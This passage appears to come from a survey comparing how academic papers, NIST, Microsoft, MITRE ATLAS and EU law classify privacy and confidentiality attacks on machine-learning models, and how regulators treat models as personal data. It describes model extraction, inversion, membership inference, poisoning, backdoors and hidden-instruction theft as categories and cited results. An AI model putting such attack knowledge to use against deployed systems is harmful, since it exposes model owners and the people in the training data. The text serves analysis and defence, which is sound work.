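One table in the survey has rows for the attacker's access and columns for the attacker's goal. For the two integrity goals, "misprediction" (any wrong answer) and "source-target misprediction" (a chosen wrong answer), the version below gives only the number of works cited. The other three columns are under the heading "Privacy".

| Attacker's access | Misprediction | Source-target misprediction | Membership | Training-data extraction | Model extraction |
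|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, sets inputs directly | 3 | 3 | – | Ateniese and colleagues | – |
| White-box, through the pipeline only | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Black-box, sees scores | 1 | – | Shokri and colleagues | Fredrikson and colleagues (warfarin) | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Black-box, no scores, has training data | 3 | – | – | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Black-box, no scores, no training data | 2 | – | – | – | – |
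| Black-box, through the pipeline only | 1 | – | – | – | – |

The first row lists Ateniese and colleagues under training-data extraction, although their attack recovers no training records. The table has no column for property inference.

An attacker who works "through the pipeline only" (second row) cannot set the model's inputs directly and may, for example, have to hold a printed picture up to a camera. The survey lists no privacy attack of this kind.

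The third row, which describes the access that most hosted services sold, has three of the five privacy entries. The warfarin attack fits its column poorly because it guessed genotypes almost as well for patients outside the training data as for those inside it. Papernot and colleagues question whether the genotypes came from the model or from the strong correlation between genes and doses. They discuss the 2015 face attack in their text but leave it out of the table.

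The original label for the fourth and fifth rows is "Input x only". This evidently means that the attacker sees no confidence scores but may still see the predicted labels, since the fifth row includes the attack on MetaMind's classifier, which relied on the labels that MetaMind returned.

Tramèr and colleagues appear again in the fourth row, for attackers who have training data. Their label-only attacks did not need this data, so the entry belongs one row lower. Papernot and colleagues also write that extraction does not scale once a service hides its scores. This claim is too strong for linear models, which Tramèr and colleagues had copied using only labels.

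The MetaMind attack appears only under misprediction, even though the attackers trained a substitute model on MetaMind's answers. The last row could also have listed model extraction, because Tramèr and colleagues had copied linear models without setting their features directly.

Thirteen of the 18 privacy cells are empty, compared with four of the 12 integrity cells. Some are empty for logical reasons, since an attacker who already has a model's parameters has nothing left to extract. Others were gaps in research. Choquette-Choo and colleagues later showed, for example, that membership inference can work without scores.

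### Three risks or four properties?

Papernot and colleagues use "confidentiality" and "privacy" inconsistently. In their introduction, confidentiality is the broader term, and a breach of it may harm the privacy of the people in the training data. In their section on attackers' goals, they keep the three classic goals and add privacy as "a fourth property". The next paragraph lists the risks as failures of integrity, availability and privacy, and omits confidentiality. The table follows this list and files model extraction under privacy. Copying a weather model trained on no personal data would therefore count as a privacy breach in the table, but as a confidentiality breach under the introduction's definition.

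A month later, Papernot used a third wording in *Breaking things is easy*, a blog post with Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016). They keep the three classic goals but write that confidentiality "makes more sense when thought about as privacy". Their example is a diagnostic model that should not reveal the medical records of the patients whose data helped to train it. In this post, an attacker copies a model only to prepare adversarial examples, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker did in 2005.

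The post also gives an example of a leak that involves no theft. Smartphone keyboards learn from what their users type how to complete words. An unusual sequence of letters typed by one person should not appear as a suggestion on other people's phones unless many other users have typed it too.

### Do confidentiality and privacy belong together?

Papernot and colleagues pair integrity with availability, and confidentiality with privacy, because they see the members of each pair as closely related in goal and method, a relationship they call a duality. Attacks on integrity and availability concern the model's outputs, while attacks on confidentiality and privacy expose information about the model or its training data.

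Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed faces from a copied model. Papernot and colleagues explain more generally that models memorise part of their training data, so a stolen model may also expose the people whose data it was trained on.

The goals are less alike because the attacks harm different people. Stealing a model harms its owner, who chose to offer it, sets the price and can sue a customer who breaks the terms. When a record leaks, the person harmed is a third party who may never have dealt with the owner and may not know that the model exists.

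Each harm can also occur without the other. Medical researchers had published their warfarin formulas, so the formulas were not confidential, yet an attacker could use one to infer a patient's genotype. One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied from Amazon was trained on artificial data about circles, so the copy could not expose anyone.

Defences differ too. Differential privacy limits membership inference but does not stop a customer from copying a model. An owner can watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then test suspected copies for the same answers. This may help to prove theft, but it does not protect the privacy of people whose data was used to train the model.

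Much of the confusion comes from mixing what leaks with who is harmed. The attacks in earlier sections include every combination:

| | Harm to the owner | Harm to people in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the model | Copies of Amazon's regressions | Faces reconstructed from a copied model |
| Leak about the training data | The accent of a speech recogniser's training speakers | Membership in a hospital's training set |

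The first and last cells are clear cases of model confidentiality and personal privacy. The other two show why knowing whether the model or the data leaked is not enough to separate the categories in a taxonomy. Warfarin patients whose records were never in the training data fit neither column, although they may be harmed too.

Integrity and availability attacks more often harm the same people. An altered traffic sign endangers a car's passengers and other drivers whether it makes the car speed up or stop dead on a motorway. The two pairs are therefore similar in their methods, but less so in their victims.

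### Leaks that begin during training

Papernot and colleagues leave out confidentiality attacks during training. They argue that confidentiality at that stage depends entirely on who can get into the computers that hold the data and the model, so it is an ordinary access-control problem that the use of machine learning does not change.

The argument holds for a thief who copies a hospital's database, but not for an attacker who changes the training so that the finished model leaks more. Such an attacker may be a legitimate data contributor, whom access control would let in. The 2011 taxonomy had allowed for privacy attacks that alter the training data, and in 2014 Biggio and colleagues had imagined one that used malicious PDFs. In 2017, Yeom and colleagues showed that malicious training software could build a membership test into a model.

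Treating training separately also puts privacy attacks and their defences in different categories. Papernot and Goodfellow point out that most privacy attacks take place after training, but preventing them usually requires randomness in the learning algorithm.

*SoK* also describes a defence that adds randomness even earlier, when a company collects the data. In randomised response, each user gives the true answer with probability q and otherwise a random one. Suppose a company asks users whether they have cheated on a partner, with q = 0.5, and random answers are "yes" half the time. Users who have cheated then answer "yes" 75% of the time, and the others 25% of the time. A single answer doesn't prove whether a user has cheated, but if 40% of all answers are "yes", the company can estimate that (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30% of users have. This protects users from the company that trains the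 model, a kind of attacker that no row of the table describes.

### What changed in the 2018 version

The final version of *SoK* appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in London in April 2018. Papernot and colleagues had shortened the title to "SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning", added a citation to the 2011 Berkeley taxonomy, and dropped a theorem about the trade-off in defending against integrity attacks.

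*SoK* now defines confidentiality with respect to "the model or its data", which includes the inputs that users send to a trained model. A patient who submits a scan to a hosted diagnostic service, for example, may want to hide the scan from the service. Homomorphic encryption lets the service's model compute on the scan while it stays encrypted, but the technique is slow and allows only some kinds of arithmetic. The 2016 version also described this technique, although its definition of confidentiality covered only training data.

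The 2018 version also uses more consistent wording. Papernot and colleagues removed the sentence that listed three risks but left out confidentiality. In 2016 they referred readers to "privacy" for attacks that collect evidence about a model's characteristics, but in 2018 they called these confidentiality attacks.

The main addition is a trust model with four kinds of participant: data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders. Papernot and colleagues now say that the difference between confidentiality and privacy depends on who distrusts whom. An owner who distrusts customers needs to keep the model confidential. Customers who distrust the owner may want to keep their data confidential from the owner, or private from other customers.

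This is an improvement because a designer has to name the parties, but the list has no separate place for the people whom the training data describe. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and sells access to insurers, the hospital is the data owner and the insurers are the consumers. The patients fit neither role, although they have the most to lose from membership inference.

The table changed less, and model extraction is still under "Privacy". One new entry is a membership attack by Hayes and colleagues on generative adversarial networks, the kind of image generator that Zhang and colleagues later used to reconstruct faces. The attack uses the network's discriminator, which tends to give higher confidence scores to images from its training set. This entry fills the white-box membership cell, so six of the 18 privacy cells now have entries. The 2015 face and survey attacks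 are also listed only in the black-box row with scores, although both had worked better with white-box access.

Papernot and colleagues also say that confidentiality attacks are trivial for a white-box attacker, who already has the parameters. But they define white-box attackers to include those who know only what type of algorithm the model uses. The attack on Amazon's logistic regressions could therefore count as white-box because the attackers knew the model type, even though they still had to work out the parameters.

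### Biggio and Roli's grid

In *Wild Patterns* (2017; journal version 2018), Biggio and Roli include a category for such attackers. They divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters.

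They also doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the model. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of the things it recognises. The researchers who attacked MetaMind's classifier, for instance, knew that it classified handwritten digits.

Biggio and Roli summarise attacks in a grid with the attacker's goals as columns and the data the attacker can manipulate as rows. Biggio (2025) presented an updated version in the keynote *Wild Patterns*. The table compares the two versions.

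| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy / confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, 2017 | Evasion | – | Model extraction, model inversion |
| Test data, 2025 | Evasion | Sponge attacks | Model extraction, model inversion, membership inference |
| Training data, 2017 | Poisoning to allow later intrusions | Poisoning to maximise errors | – |
| Training data, 2025 | Backdoors, targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning, sponge poisoning | Poisoning that makes later leaks easier |

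Poisoning is tampering with training data, and sponge attacks make a model waste time or energy. The new entry in the bottom right cell is the kind of attack that Papernot and colleagues left out when they treated leaks during training as a matter of access control.

The merged last column makes it unnecessary to choose between the two terms, and Biggio kept it in 2025. It fits a broad definition of a privacy violation as obtaining private information about "the system, its users or data". But the column's description mentions only information about the model "or its users", and the people in the training data may never have used the model.

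Biggio and Roli say little about these attacks, partly because of how they model an attacker. They describe the best attack as

D* = argmax A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

where D is the attacker's initial data, Φ(D) the set of changes the attacker can make to it, θ the attacker's knowledge, and A a measure of success. For evasion, A can be the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. Biggio and Roli concentrate on evasion and poisoning because those attacks fit the formula most closely. They present extraction and inversion as ways for an attacker with limited knowledge to learn more about a classifier or its users.

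Their grid also lists "hill-climbing attacks" as another name for model inversion. In a hill-climbing attack on a fingerprint or face scanner, the attacker keeps altering an input to raise its match score, until the input resembles a user's stored template. The 2015 face attack applied the same idea to a trained classifier.

### Design principles in place of attackers' goals

Papernot (2018) deliberately departs from the classic scheme of sorting attacks by goal and phase in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, an essay based on a keynote from October 2018. He refers readers to existing surveys for that scheme and organises the essay around ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. These principles are instructions for designers, who can follow them without first deciding whether a stolen model is a privacy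 violation.

Under "complete mediation", for example, a system must check every attempt to access anything it protects. Papernot applies this to both the model and its predictions, since an attacker may want the model as intellectual property or to recover sensitive data.

"Open design" is the principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Papernot argues that hiding a model gives little protection against adversarial examples, because attackers can train a substitute by querying it. An owner may still have a commercial reason to keep the model's parameters confidential.

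"Compromise recording" means keeping reliable evidence of attacks. Papernot suggests that a service could log queries that match training records exactly or closely, and treat many such queries in a short time as a sign of membership inference. This might catch someone testing a long list of people, but an attacker interested in one patient may need only one query. The logging also requires the service to keep its training records available for comparison, which conflicts with Papernot's suggestion, under "least privilege", that a system could lose access to its training data once training ends.

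Detecting extraction looks even harder. Papernot writes that it is unclear how a service could tell an attacker's exploratory queries from those of ordinary users.

The essay also gives a reason to keep privacy and model confidentiality separate, although Papernot does not make this argument. With differential privacy, a designer can state a privacy requirement precisely and track whether training has met it. In PATE, the designer splits the sensitive data among many "teacher" models, which vote on labels for a "student" model. Each training record affects only one teacher, and therefore at most one vote per label, and the designer can calculate from the logged votes how much of the privacy budget ε the training has used. Papernot offers no comparable measure of how much a service's answers reveal about the model.

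## Official taxonomies: NIST, MITRE, Microsoft and European law, 2019 onwards

In autumn 2019, three groups published lists of attacks on machine learning for readers outside academic research, such as engineers, lawyers and policymakers. All three lists included inversion, membership inference and extraction, which were then three to five years old. The groups largely agreed on which attacks mattered but gave the resulting harm different names.

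### NIST's draft of 2019

In 2019, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues proposed a standard vocabulary for NIST in a draft titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269). The draft combined more than a dozen academic surveys, including the one by Papernot and colleagues. Four of the five authors worked for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

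Tabassi and colleagues divide attacks on a trained model into two classes. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In an "oracle" attack, the attacker sends inputs through a programming interface and studies the outputs to learn about the model or its data. The oracle class contains only extraction, inversion and membership inference, and property inference does not appear.

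Oracle attacks are named after a form of access, which causes some difficulty. The 2015 face attack worked best on a downloaded model, without an oracle. The attack on MetaMind's classifier did use an oracle, but its purpose was to cause errors. Tabassi and colleagues treat cases like MetaMind's as two successive attacks, in which an oracle attack produces a substitute model and an evasion attack uses it.

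They list the consequences of attacks separately, because the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker intended. They also define confidentiality and privacy more clearly than Papernot and colleagues had. An attacker violates confidentiality by obtaining usable information about the model or its data, and also violates privacy if that information is personal. Copying Amazon's model of artificial circles therefore violates only confidentiality, while learning that a patient's record was in a hospital's training set violates both.

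The draft is less consistent about whose privacy these attacks violate. In the main text, the victims may be people "either included in the training data or not", which would cover every warfarin patient whose genotype an attacker infers. The glossary mentions only people in the training data. The draft also makes a mistake in one description of membership inference, calling it a test of whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data. Shokri and colleagues drew their members and non-members from the same distribution, so such a test could not have told them apart.

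NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first draft of a new taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2.

### NIST's edition of 2025

In March 2025, NIST published the latest final edition of AI 100-2, by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Maia Hamin and three co-authors. It treats predictive models, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. Attackers of predictive models have three main goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise.

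The 2025 edition no longer has a heading for confidentiality. It treats the confidentiality of a model as part of privacy, whereas the 2019 draft treated privacy as part of confidentiality. Hamin and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more usual term in computer security, but they follow machine learning researchers, who have tended to use "privacy" for leaks about both the model and the data.

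Privacy compromise has four entries for predictive models: model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference and property inference. Model inversion has no entry of its own. The 2015 face attack and attribute inference both come under reconstruction, although according to the text the face attack recovers typical images of a class, not the training data.

The edition lists six capabilities that an attacker may have:

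- **Training data control:** inserting or changing some of the training records.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters.
- **Testing data control:** altering the inputs to a trained model.
- **Label limit:** being unable to choose the labels of the training records. This is really a restriction on the attacker.
- **Source code control:** changing the learning algorithm or the software it relies on.
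- **Query access:** sending inputs to a model and receiving labels or confidence scores.

The example of query access is a model that a cloud provider hosts as a service. Query access appears beside all three goals in the diagram of attacks on predictive models. An attacker can use it to slow a model down with inputs that take a lot of computation, to find inputs that the model misclassifies, or to extract information. The Berkeley taxonomy's "exploratory" category had made it hard to see that one capability could serve several goals.

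The new category still groups attackers who see only labels with those who see every score, regardless of how many queries they make. Some extraction attacks also don't require query access. Hamin and colleagues mention researchers who recovered simple neural networks by measuring electromagnetic signals from the hardware.

They claim too broadly that Jagielski and colleagues showed exact extraction of machine learning models to be impossible. Exact extraction is impossible for many neural networks, but not for the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied.

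Putting model extraction under "privacy" could also lead a reader to choose the wrong defence. Hamin and colleagues warn that differential privacy guarantees no protection against extraction, and that organisations often choose a large ε to keep their results accurate. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which in theory lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of about 330 million.

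For generative models, the index lists membership inference and the theft of a model's hidden instructions, but not model extraction. The omission is surprising because Carlini and colleagues had extracted a layer from OpenAI's models a year earlier, and the dispute over distillation has since made it more noticeable.

### Microsoft's lists

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) lists model inversion, membership inference and "model stealing" as failures of confidentiality. Its scheme covers 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of accident. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and three colleagues, all from Microsoft or Harvard, wrote the paper for software developers and lawyers, and tested the scheme with 23 outside partners.

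For each attack they also ask whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules on access. In these three attacks the attacker does not, because they send queries just as an ordinary user would. This can be reconciled with their definition of confidentiality, under which only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model, by separating access to the interface from access to what it reveals. A customer may be authorised to send queries but not to have the model's weights. The distinction matters to lawyers because a law against unauthorised access to computers may not cover a customer who only sends queries.

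Some of the examples are unreliable. To illustrate membership inference, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from attributes such as age and hospital, but that was the task of the model under attack, not the attackers' aim. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) repeated the mistake in a guide that Microsoft's engineers use to sort reports of security flaws. An engineer who relied on this example could miss a real membership inference attack.

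Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) replaced "confidentiality" with a more precise heading, "inferential information disclosure", for flaws that let someone infer protected information from a model's behaviour. The heading covers an attacker who works out a model's weights from its answers, while downloading the weights from a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure. A flaw counts only if an attacker could reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", for which Microsoft gives no figure.

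The new classification avoids the ambiguous term "model inversion". It cites the warfarin study under attribute inference and the face study under training data reconstruction. But reconstruction means recovering individual records, so an attack that produces a single image averaging seven photographs may not qualify.

Microsoft rates each flaw from low to critical, depending on how sensitive the information is. In a version from November 2024, the highest possible rating is critical for model stealing, important for attribute inference and reconstruction, and moderate for membership inference and property inference. Microsoft sells access to its models, so it has a reason to rank theft first. But the ranking understates some harms to individuals. Membership inference is rated moderate at most, even when it reveals a diagnosis by showing that someone's data was in a training set of HIV patients.

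### MITRE's ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) began as a matrix of threats to machine learning and is now a regularly updated catalogue. It follows MITRE's older catalogue of hacking methods in breaking an attack into steps. Each step has a "tactic", which is the attacker's goal at that point, and "techniques" for achieving it.

The July 2026 version lists "AI Model Inference API Access" as a separate technique. MITRE describes it as legitimate access that an attacker can use to study a model, prepare altered inputs or test them. Other entries cover full access to a model, access to the physical place where a system collects its data, and indirect access through a product that contains a model. A spammer who can only watch which emails get through has indirect access.

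The three attacks are grouped under a separate entry, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", as "Infer Training Data Membership", "Invert AI Model" and "Extract AI Model". Exfiltration is the security term for getting data out of a system. The membership entry also covers learning facts about a whole training set, as Ateniese and colleagues did.

Because MITRE records the steps of an attack, it can also distinguish two reasons for copying a model, even when the queries are identical. If a customer copies a model to avoid paying for queries, that is extraction, and the resulting harm has its own entry, "AI Intellectual Property Theft". If an attacker copies one to prepare adversarial examples, as Papernot and colleagues did with MetaMind's classifier, that is training a proxy model.

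MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. It grades extraction as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents, and inversion and membership inference as only "Feasible", meaning that researchers have shown they work. This distinction is useful because some lists present all three as equally common threats. However, victims of membership inference would rarely find out about it, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none have happened.

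### Informational and behavioural harms

The earliest of the three 2019 lists, *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), came from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, and two software companies. It divides harms into two kinds instead of using the three classic security goals. Informational harms are leaks, including membership inference, inversion and extraction. Behavioural harms come from manipulating a model's behaviour through its training data or its inputs.

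This division removes the need to choose between "privacy" and "confidentiality". Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues nevertheless treat extraction as a privacy weakness in itself because, they argue, models retain traces of their training data. This does not hold in general, since many models contain no personal data.

They are more persuasive about people who were never in the training data. Their example is a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from recordings of their voices. Such a model may reveal a diagnosis from any child's speech, so protecting the children in the original study does not protect others. The same is true of warfarin patients outside the training data, whom most other schemes don't cover.

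### What the headings mean in practice

The table shows where each scheme puts the three attacks and how it treats query access.

| Scheme | Inversion | Membership inference | Extraction | Does it name query access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, September 2019 | Informational harm | Informational harm | Informational harm | No |
| Tabassi and colleagues, October 2019 | Oracle attack; confidentiality, and privacy if personal | Oracle attack; confidentiality, and privacy if personal | Oracle attack; confidentiality | Yes, as an "oracle" |
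| Siva Kumar and colleagues, November 2019 | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Only in defining "black-box" |
| Microsoft, version of November 2024 | Inferential disclosure, as attribute inference or reconstruction | Inferential disclosure | Inferential disclosure, as model stealing | Only in defining the category |
| Hamin and colleagues, March 2025 | Privacy compromise, under reconstruction | Privacy compromise | Privacy compromise | Yes, as one of six capabilities |
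| MITRE, version of July 2026 | Exfiltration through the interface | Exfiltration through the interface | Exfiltration through the interface | Yes, as a separate technique |

If a customer copied a model that a hospital hosts online, the hospital's security staff would record it as a breach of confidentiality under NIST's 2019 draft, but as a privacy compromise under the 2025 edition. A manager who read "privacy compromise" might conclude that patients' data had leaked.

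Hamin and colleagues address this confusion in a footnote, which defines "privacy violation" as the loss of confidential information about a model. The theft may also be a privacy event in the everyday sense if it leads to further harm to individuals, such as the exposure of their data, so the staff would need to record separately what leaked and whom it could hurt. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the heading alone does not oblige the hospital to tell anyone, and any such duty has to come from the law.

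### "Confidentiality attacks" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's credit or help to select job applicants. For the security of these systems, Article 15(5) requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, and "confidentiality attacks or model flaws".

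The Act does not define confidentiality attacks. Its introductory recitals give membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, so the term almost certainly covers it. Inversion and extraction fit the ordinary meaning of the term, and Siva Kumar and colleagues had used "confidentiality" for all three. But a provider cannot tell from the text how much leakage is acceptable, or whether it must protect its own trade secrets as carefully as other people's data.

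Article 15(5) also requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That requirement would not cover most of the attacks described here, because the attacker is often a paying customer and alters nothing. Whether the law covers them therefore depends largely on the words "confidentiality attacks".

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. The provider of a credit-scoring model would have to comply by the 2027 date,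 while the 2028 date would apply to warfarin-dosing software if it counted as a high-risk medical device.

### When is a model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, but only to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Personal data includes pseudonymised data, such as medical records in which a hospital has replaced names with codes, because anyone with the key can restore the names.

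In *Algorithms That Remember* (2018), the legal and computing scholars Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that some models resemble pseudonymised records. They imagine an organisation that has a model and a dataset about certain people, but not the model's training data. The organisation may be able to use the model to tell which of those people were in the training data, or to recover further facts about those who were. Its own dataset then works like the key that links pseudonymised records to people, and the model may legally be personal data.

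Their account of inversion requires an attack to work better on people in the training data than on others. The 2015 survey attacks fit this requirement better than the warfarin attack, which worked almost as well on patients outside the training data.

The comparison with pseudonymised records has limits, because a key restores every name with certainty, whereas these attacks usually produce a probability, and often only for some people. Veale and colleagues therefore claim only that some models could be personal data. If a model is personal data, the people in its training data might have rights to see or erase their data, and a company that bought the model would take on legal duties towards them. They also question how useful some of these rights would be, since removing one person's record seldom changes a model much.

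Regulators have since disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board concluded that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

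For a model to count as anonymous, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. The probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

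The Board suggests that authorities look at how thoroughly the developer has tested the model against known attacks, such as attribute inference, membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. Developers can thus use experiments that researchers devised to expose a danger as evidence that a model is safe. The developer has to keep this evidence. If an authority cannot confirm that the model is anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed to account for its use of the data.

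The Board's test sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and attack results are hard to translate into one. Even the best-protected network that Jebreel and Sánchez tested exposed a few members of its training set, and authorities might disagree about whether that is insignificant. Domingo-Ferrer thinks EU rules already treat releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its data, but the Board's test at least lets a developer prove that a model is less risky.

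Whether the GDPR applies has since come to depend more on who has the model and how they can use it. In July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, advised developers to test their models with attacks and document the results. It also accepted that a system built around a non-anonymous model could fall outside the GDPR if safeguards make it sufficiently unlikely that users could extract personal data. Restricting query access could therefore change a system's legal status. Relying on this is risky, because attackers have repeatedly found ways around rounded or hidden confidence scores.

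In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Data protection rules may not apply to a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people, even if they apply to the sender. The case, between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, concerned written comments that the agency had passed to a consultancy. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, a model could be personal data for a hospital that has its patients' records but not for a customer who knows nothing about the patients.

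If a customer copies a hospital's model, the hospital may have to report the theft under the GDPR, which requires an organisation to notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A formula that predicts missed appointments using two weights and a constant, fitted to thousands of patients, would almost certainly be anonymous, and the hospital would have lost only a trade secret. But if the model were a kernel logistic regression that stores some patients' records among its parameters, the customer would have those records too. The hospital would then probably have to report the breach, even though every query came through the interface it had provided.
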